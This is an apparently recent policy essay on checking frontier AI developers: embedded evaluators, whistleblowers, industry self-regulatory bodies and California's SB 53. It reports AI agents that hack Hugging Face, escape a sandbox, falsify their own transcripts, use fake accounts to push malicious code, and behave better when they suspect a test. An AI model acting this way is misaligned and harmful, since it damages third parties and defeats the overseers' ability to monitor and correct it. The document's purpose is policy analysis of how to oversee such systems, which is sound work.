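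Nobody was hurt, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. He is concerned that equally misaligned but more capable agents could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI paused some training after the attack. In a separate exercise published in October, researchers from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. That month OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it was monitoring every evaluation of its most capable models, and every run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

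### Who pays, who chooses and who can end the arrangement

METR does not take payment from developers for this kind of assessment, and said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That protects it from the most obvious conflict of interest, though it did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation, a contribution METR valued at about $400,000. Companies still control much of the rest of the process. OpenAI decided to invite METR, chose the questions and could remove non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version.

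METR writes that its staff knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no reason to think it hid anything important. But an evaluator that needs a company's invitation has an incentive to soften its criticism, and that incentive is stronger for an auditor the company also pays.

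*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He also argues that METR is too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

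METR's later reviews weaken the first objection, that it is too friendly to criticise Anthropic. METR called the company's risk report far from adequate and published its view that the company's models had plausibly crossed the threshold for automated research. The objection about authority is much harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor, who has a legal right to see the records and is backed by an agency that can order the bank to change. METR can only publish, within limits that Anthropic helps to set.

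Companies have good reasons to be careful about what they share with outsiders. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Still, an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets would be an attractive target, so any law that gives outsiders more access also has to require them to protect what they learn.

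### Employees and the right to speak

Employees see more than any visitor and can tell an evaluator where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

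The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the evidence is mostly internal messages and confidential rules. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a real rule while trying to keep an evaluator informed. Other employees have seen colleagues who worked on safety lose their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information. If they become afraid to answer an evaluator's questions without a lawyer, employee-like access will be much less useful.

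Existing law protects only some employees who report dangers. California's disclosure law of 2025 covers those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law does not list private evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients, and it may not cover engineers who work on something else. Federal laws protect people who report particular offences, such as securities fraud, but a company can make a dangerous decision without committing any of those offences.

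Anthropic and OpenAI both support mandatory whistleblower protection across the industry, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. To cover a case like Korbak's, a law would have to extend protection to disclosures made to approved evaluators and say which information employees may give them. Clear rules would also help the companies, which could still dismiss someone who passed trade secrets to a rival.

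### Choosing the checker

Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors to companies at random. Suppose there are ten approved firms and one is lenient. A company that chooses its own assessor can hire the lenient one every year, whereas under random assignment it would get that firm about one year in ten. The other nine would also have less reason to be lenient, because pleasing a client would not win them the next contract. Random assignment only works if there are enough competent assessors. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in frontier models and must not hold equity in the company they assess, and few organisations meet both conditions.

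The other large developers take different positions on outside scrutiny. OpenAI wants every state AI law to require independent audits. Google proposes using established audit firms, which would make assessors easier to find, but these firms have more experience checking procedures than judging whether a model is dangerous. Google's plan also includes procedural protections for the companies under audit. Microsoft's 2023 proposal ties outside testing to a licence, so a bad result would have consequences. Meta's main policy statement does not mention external audits, although Meta signed the accord that calls for them.

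Random assignment prevents a company from choosing a friendly assessor, but the public also needs a way to recognise a poor one. Cotra suggests that evaluators publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, so that other scientists can judge their work. Publication would also let rival companies copy safety techniques that they can't easily discuss in private. The November assessment of Anthropic shows how much a company's right to redact can limit what evaluators publish. A regulator, rather than the company, could make the final decision on disputed redactions.

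After the Hugging Face attack, METR also asked companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and open the most serious ones to independent investigation, The Decoder reported. METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies earlier in the year. If the log were compulsory, investigators would not have to wait for a company to invite them. In his second essay, Amodei asked Congress to require both audits and embedded evaluators by law, which could also stop a company from ending the arrangement when it became inconvenient.

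### When a model suspects a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. If a model then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, even an accurate record of the test will misrepresent its usual behaviour. This problem affects evaluators, auditors and employees alike, and legal access does not solve it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of risky situations, recognises a share q of tests, and behaves perfectly in every test it recognises. The evaluator will then measure a rate of

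p × (1 − q)

If p is 5% and q is 90%, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in 0.5% of tests, or 5 times in 1,000 instead of 50. More tests of the same kind would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number. This is close to the worst case, because a model that notices a test may not change its behaviour. But models already notice tests often. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

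An earlier test by the same institute shows how hard the results are to interpret. The institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute, which both studied the incident, disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the newer models suspecting a test.

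Records of ordinary work partly solve this problem, because a model has less reason to suspect a test during such work. Those records exist only inside the company, which is a strong argument for embedded evaluators. But the Hugging Face investigation found that the agents wrongly expected a grader to read their transcripts and put considerable effort into finding ways to alter them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. A regulator that could demand every log would still need to know that the models had not tampered with them.

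## Industry bodies that write and enforce rules under state supervision

American stockbrokers fund a private organisation that inspects them, and they cannot turn its inspectors away. METR, by contrast, can inspect Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is among those who want something like the brokers' system of supervised self-regulation for AI.

### FINRA and the SEC

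The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises the brokers' organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how they divide the work. The law requires every brokerage firm to join FINRA before trading securities. FINRA writes rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and the supervision of employees. The SEC must approve major changes after a period of public comment, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days.

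FINRA examines its members and investigates suspected breaches. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

According to Thomas, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. It employs about 4,000 people. By its own statistics, it imposed about $88 million in fines in 2023, less than $30,000 per member firm. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks its fines are too low. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) quotes him as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations".

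Bennett's complaint is easy to put into numbers. If a firm gains g by breaking a rule, and the industry body catches it with probability q, a fine F deters the firm only if

qF > g

In the invented example used earlier, a developer saved $80 million by skipping a precaution. If an AI industry body caught half of all such breaches, the fine would have to exceed $160 million to deter the developer, nearly twice what FINRA imposed on the whole brokerage industry in 2023. Suspending a model might be a stronger deterrent, because developers earn back much of a model's training cost in its first few months of sales.

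FINRA has also been slow to use some of its powers. Kahn reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, counted at least 13 firms that deserved the label.

Self-regulation can also help firms act together against their customers. In 1994 researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange almost never quoted certain popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the dealers' profit margins wide. The dealers' own regulator, FINRA's predecessor, had not stopped them. Thomas notes that the SEC responded by requiring more diverse governing boards, with seats reserved for the public. He considers this long history of scandal and reform an advantage over untested designs, which is fair as long as a supervisor is willing to impose the reforms.

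Courts limit how much power a private body can have. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI industry body would probably face the same limit, so its heaviest penalty would be delayed until the supervising agency could review it.

### Why nuclear operators listened to one another

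In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within a year, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities, who can recognize a well-run control room and know where to look for problems in a badly run one. INPO then grades the plant.

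No government agency approves INPO's standards, so it is not supervised as FINRA is. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) explains why utilities took it seriously anyway. They believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every nuclear plant in the country, so each had a stake in how the others behaved. INPO also announced its grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, where anyone with a poor grade had to sit among peers who knew that his plant endangered theirs. The utilities' joint insurer also required INPO membership.

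Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed until the government stepped in. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left.

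Peer inspection can also miss physical danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had visited while the hole was growing. American plants became much more reliable after 1979, but the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed.

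### What happened when chemical companies had no sanctions

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the main American chemical industry trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept principles and codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In its early years the programme had neither independent inspections nor explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

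King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using data on more than 3,000 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that plants reported to a federal register, weighted each chemical by how harmful it was, and calculated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given line of business. They then compared members with non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

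Companies chose whether to join, so some other difference between the groups could explain part of this result. But a later study using a different method, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), also found harm. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Members may have relied on the programme's good name instead of working to cut pollution.

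The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), estimating that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 70%. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, shared codes help companies avoid losses they would bear themselves but do little about harm to others. An AI industry body without penalties might therefore be quite good at stopping agents from damaging a developer's own systems but much worse at preventing harm to third parties.

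### What went wrong at Boeing

Aircraft certification is an example of a regulator delegating checks to the companies it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to check everything itself. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed the employees who did this work. They had a legal duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid them and made decisions about their careers.

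The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities, found that the FAA had not known enough about the software to judge it. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the information that reached the FAA was fragmented. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its own employees who were working on the FAA's behalf.

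The House of Representatives' transportation committee reached similar conclusions in its final report in September 2020. It blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software and called the result catastrophic. Some employees acting for the FAA knew of this but did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

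The FAA had the legal power to ground the aircraft or refuse to certify it. But an agency that delegates most of the checking may not know when to use that power, and over time it can lose the expertise to recognise a problem. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that, among other things, requires the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose to do the checking.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

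*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) helps explain these records. It describes enforcement as a pyramid, in which a regulator starts with advice and persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if a firm resists, and can finally take away its licence. Most firms cooperate at the first stage because they know the regulator can go further. The intermediate penalties matter too, because a regulator that can only advise a firm or revoke its licence will hesitate to revoke it, and the firm knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite also want public-interest groups to have access to the regulator's information and take part in its decisions, so that the regulator cannot quietly become too friendly with the industry.

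In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when firms do what they promise, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Some of these facilities had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. They were more likely to follow through if regulators often inspected them and their competitors, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record. Facilities that had committed without an explicit threat of punishment were also more likely to follow through. These findings give some support to starting with voluntary rules, but only where inspectors already visit regularly, and no government agency regularly inspects frontier AI companies.

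Frontier AI shares some of the conditions that made INPO work. There are few companies, they understand each other's technology, and a disaster at one would hurt the rest. Anthropic says this in its prospectus. A dozen members are also much easier to watch than FINRA's 3,000. Thomas points out that a fraudster such as Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers.

Nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer who showed a visitor from another utility how to prevent a fault was not helping a competitor take customers. AI companies sell to the same customers and guard their methods closely, so a developer might refuse to let its rivals' engineers in, or suspect that a harsh report was meant to delay its next release. Professional inspectors who work only for the industry body would reduce this problem, but the body would have to recruit them from the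 companies they inspect.

INPO's inspectors also knew how to run a reactor safely, but there is much less agreement on what makes a frontier model safe. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three specialists who include former AI officials, write that there is no settled science of frontier assessment and that a one-time certificate does not work for a system that keeps changing. They would instead certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring.

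The largest gap is in government enforcement power. The NRC could close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, and the SEC can overrule FINRA. An AI body created without a law would have no comparable authority behind it. The proposals for AI differ most on what government authority would back such a body.

### Three designs for an AI body

Google calls its proposed body a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Thomas, a law student at Harvard, published his design in Lawfare in April 2026, two months before Google's. Hassabis published his in July, in the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The organisations they describe look similar, but they differ in how they deal with a company that refuses to comply.

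| | Money | Staff | Control | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Industry | Specialists on market-rate salaries, with security clearances | Independent directors and industry representatives; a federal agency has a veto | No penalty named |
| Thomas | Fees from AI companies | Specialists on market wages, with company researchers on loan | One board seat per company, plus independent directors; a new agency has the final say | Suspension of the model, fines or, in extreme cases, a ban on operating |
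| Hassabis | Mostly industry | Technical specialists, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives, under federal oversight | At first nothing; later, no access to the US market |

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes that a company become a member of the FARO once it has developed a frontier model. The threshold would be 10^26 training operations until the FARO or a federal standards institute replaced it with a test of what models can do. Before releasing a significantly new model, the company would tell the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate standards. This self-certification resembles Boeing's arrangement, except that Boeing's employees had a legal duty to the regulator.

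Annual audits would check these statements afterwards, with three protections for the companies. Auditors would see only predefined sets of documents, such as model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. The company could respond to problems and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report. The final report would go to the FARO confidentially. Letting a company correct its mistakes is reasonable, and INPO also kept its grades private. But INPO's inspectors walked around the plant and chose what to examine. An auditor who saw only a standard set of documents could not have found the transcripts that Anthropic missed in its own search.

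Google says the kind of body it has in mind writes and enforces binding rules, and it expects audits to move from checking procedure to checking substance as standards develop. A FARO could therefore become much stronger. Google does not say what would happen in the meantime to a company that refused to join, made a false statement or failed an audit.

Thomas proposes that Congress create a supervising agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, the existing industry group, as the self-regulatory body. Congress would require companies above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join the Forum. In his example, a developer whose model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk has to submit the results of further safety tests before release. Poor results mean more safeguards or no release. If the developer releases the model anyway, the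 Forum can suspend it and impose fines with the force of federal law. If the Forum does nothing, the agency could go to court itself, provided Congress gives it that power.

Unlike Responsible Care, Thomas's plan includes the threat of action by the agency. His plan for the board is weaker. He calls for strong independent representation but does not set a number of independent directors, and if twelve companies each held a seat, it would take thirteen to outvote them. FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber those from the industry. Under Thomas's plan, the agency could insist on strong independent representation when it approves appointments.

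He also rejects designs in which several private bodies compete for members and offer them protection from lawsuits. A company could avoid the strictest body by joining another or none, so a careful developer would still lose business to a careless one. Requiring companies to join a single body removes that option. It also lets rivals agree on safety standards without breaking antitrust law, because Congress would have authorised the arrangement.

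Hassabis would start with a voluntary system in which developers submit models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safeguards. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger seemed serious enough.

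Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He gave no date for the change from voluntary to compulsory testing and did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said he understood the pragmatic argument for a voluntary start but called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Bengio is right to ask for one, because companies that dislike the tests would have a reason to keep finding faults in them.

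Denying market access also does little about models that a company keeps for itself. A developer could use an untested model to automate its research for months and submit the model for testing only when it wanted to sell it. As a partial remedy, Nguyen and colleagues would tie the funding companies provide to guaranteed access to their models, including internal ones, over several years, so that a company could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

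They also want to keep AI companies from funding the work of setting safety standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and many ratings turned out to be far too generous. Under the proposal, AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, but only neutral funders outside the industry could pay for the work of defining "safe". Independent institutions would then do the testing. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but it gives up some of the speed and inside knowledge that make self-regulation attractive, and it depends on finding neutral funders.

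### The missing supervisor

Hassabis's plan won unusually broad support in July. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and that Elon Musk called it a good starting point. David Sacks, who opposes a government-run approval process, thought the plan had merit and preferred it to direct regulation. The White House considered a version under the SEC, which Kahn says is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies. The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

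Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead without the government. Stan, citing a report by The Information, writes that they hoped to launch their Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had not set out how it would enforce any of this. Without a supervisor or compulsory membership, it would resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA, although Responsible Care lacked certified auditors in its early years.

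Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He said the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Gomez competes with these labs, but the example of the Nasdaq dealers shows that his concern is reasonable. Thomas replies that compliance would add little to the billions that a frontier model already costs, and that a public agency could strike down rules meant to keep competitors out. The second point holds only if an agency supervises the body.

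Meta may stay out of the standards body. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Two weeks later, Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, under which each company sets its own controls and hires its own auditor. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but the accord gives no signatory the right to inspect or punish another.

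## Laws that make companies publish and follow their safety plans

Unlike the White House accord, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets the state punish a developer for ignoring its own safety rules. Since 1 January 2026, the act has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has imposed duties that go further.

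### Who SB 53 covers and what they must disclose

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

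GovBuddy's *SB 53*, which reproduces the law, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. They include the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, its use of outside assessors, and the dangers of models used only by its own staff. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as what the model is for.

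SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The risk that a model will help defraud a million people separately would probably not qualify, however large the total loss.

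Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES accepts the risk summaries and incident reports confidentially, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

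The law's whistleblower rules cover only safety staff. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. If a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking. Under that law, an engineer is better protected when reporting that the company is violating its framework than when reporting a grave danger that breaks no rule.

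Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face this fine.

### What changes when breaking the plan becomes unlawful

Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had deceived customers. In California, failing to comply is now a violation even if nobody gets hurt. A materially false or misleading statement about compliance is also a violation, unless the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A large developer also can't abolish its framework to escape these obligations.

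A company can still weaken its safety plan under SB 53, which requires it to describe how it approaches each of the ten subjects but sets no minimum level of protection. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to hold back dangerous models. It required Anthropic to publish and justify the change, which the company did, but gave no official the power to refuse it.

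In a dispute that began the same month, whether OpenAI broke SB 53 depends largely on what it meant by the wording of its own safety framework. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that triggered the framework's High cybersecurity threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it released with the model.

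This gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. A promise to run a named test within 30 days is easier to break than a promise of "appropriate testing". The attorney general could argue that a very vague framework fails to describe the company's approach, but that case would be harder to win.

The fine is also small. The developer in the earlier invented example saved $80 million by skipping a precaution, so a $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state caught every breach. The total cost would be higher than the fine, because the state might count several violations and a public lawsuit would do further damage. Still, a company with revenue above $500 million can easily afford the fine.

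John Bailey makes the best case for such a modest law in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026). He argues that requiring transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A legislature that wrote specific tests into law in 2023 would have had to replace most of them by now. SB 53 avoids that problem by letting companies update their own rules, but it also lets them decide how strict those rules are.

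### The first year of SB 53

The law's biggest test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that the law also did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

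The definition of a critical safety incident has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through these elements one by one soon after the attack, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The attack happened during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. They found the increase in catastrophic risk hardest to establish, since the attack injured nobody and cost little. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models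 Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler explanation, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The text of the law favours Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of that exclusion.

METR's investigation in August strengthened the case for deception, because it found that agents had falsified some of their own records. But a developer has only 15 days after discovering an incident to decide whether it is reportable, and METR published its findings six weeks after the attack. Arnold and Llerena call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Reports are meant to help officials find out how serious an incident was, but the duty to report depends on the company already knowing how serious it was.

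It is hard to tell how well companies are following the rest of the law. They have published frameworks and model reports, but most large developers did so before 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Her uncertainty is partly due to how much of the reporting is confidential, and is not evidence that companies are breaking the law. Starting in January 2027, the emergency office and the attorney general must produce anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports.

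The most prominent enforcement step so far has been Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which he announced after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The investigation could extend beyond incident reporting to other questions, such as whether OpenAI followed its own framework.

OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 until the governor signed it, asked California in August to strengthen it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would have covered the Hugging Face incident. It might not cover the agent that escaped OpenAI's sandbox in September and contacted a public chatbot, although such an escape is also a warning sign.

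On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), who reviewed the new California bills in *RTFB*, thinks it would bring the law closer to what it should have been.

### Disclosure as a way to buy evidence

California chose disclosure partly because it did not know what stricter rules should contain. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier, stricter bill. The report summed up its approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., November 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how to put that approach into practice. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

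SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies check the claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules. On this view, letting companies set their own standards is not a serious flaw, because the law is a first step that other states and countries can also learn from.

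The Carnegie group says California still needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. SB 53 addresses recursive self-improvement only indirectly, through the summaries of risk from internal use.

The second gap damages the argument most, because the law is supposed to produce evidence. The public learned about the most informative AI incident of the year because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it and OpenAI let investigators in. Officials would have learned little even from a compulsory report, which must give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what a regulator would want to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how the company detected the breach, and whether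 it had seen earlier warnings.

They would make companies report surprising capabilities and security failures before anyone gets hurt, and would let an agency demand details and change which events must be reported. To reduce the burden, companies could file a brief notice first and a full account once they have dealt with the problem. They also want officials to pass reports on to people who can use them, because a state emergency office can do little with evidence of a national security threat if it isn't allowed to share it.

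Disclosure laws can provide evidence in time only if small failures come before large ones. So far they have, and Hugging Face is a good example. But if the first clear sign of danger were itself a catastrophe, a law that mostly requires reports after deaths or billion-dollar losses would provide evidence too late. That risk is a strong reason to lower the reporting threshold but a weaker reason to abandon disclosure, because nobody could write good substantive rules without the same information.

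### New York, Illinois and the bills that failed

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The act originally differed a good deal from SB 53, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two into line, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed in July with a law built on the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws define a critical safety incident the same way, so none clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

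| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days or 72 hours (accounts differ) |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | For safety staff | None | Yes, with extra duties on internal reporting |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

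New York also lets its Department of Financial Services make rules, so the department could fill gaps without waiting for the legislature. California's emergency office has no comparable general power. When the Illinois bill passed, Particle News reported the deadline as 72 hours, but a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives 15 days.

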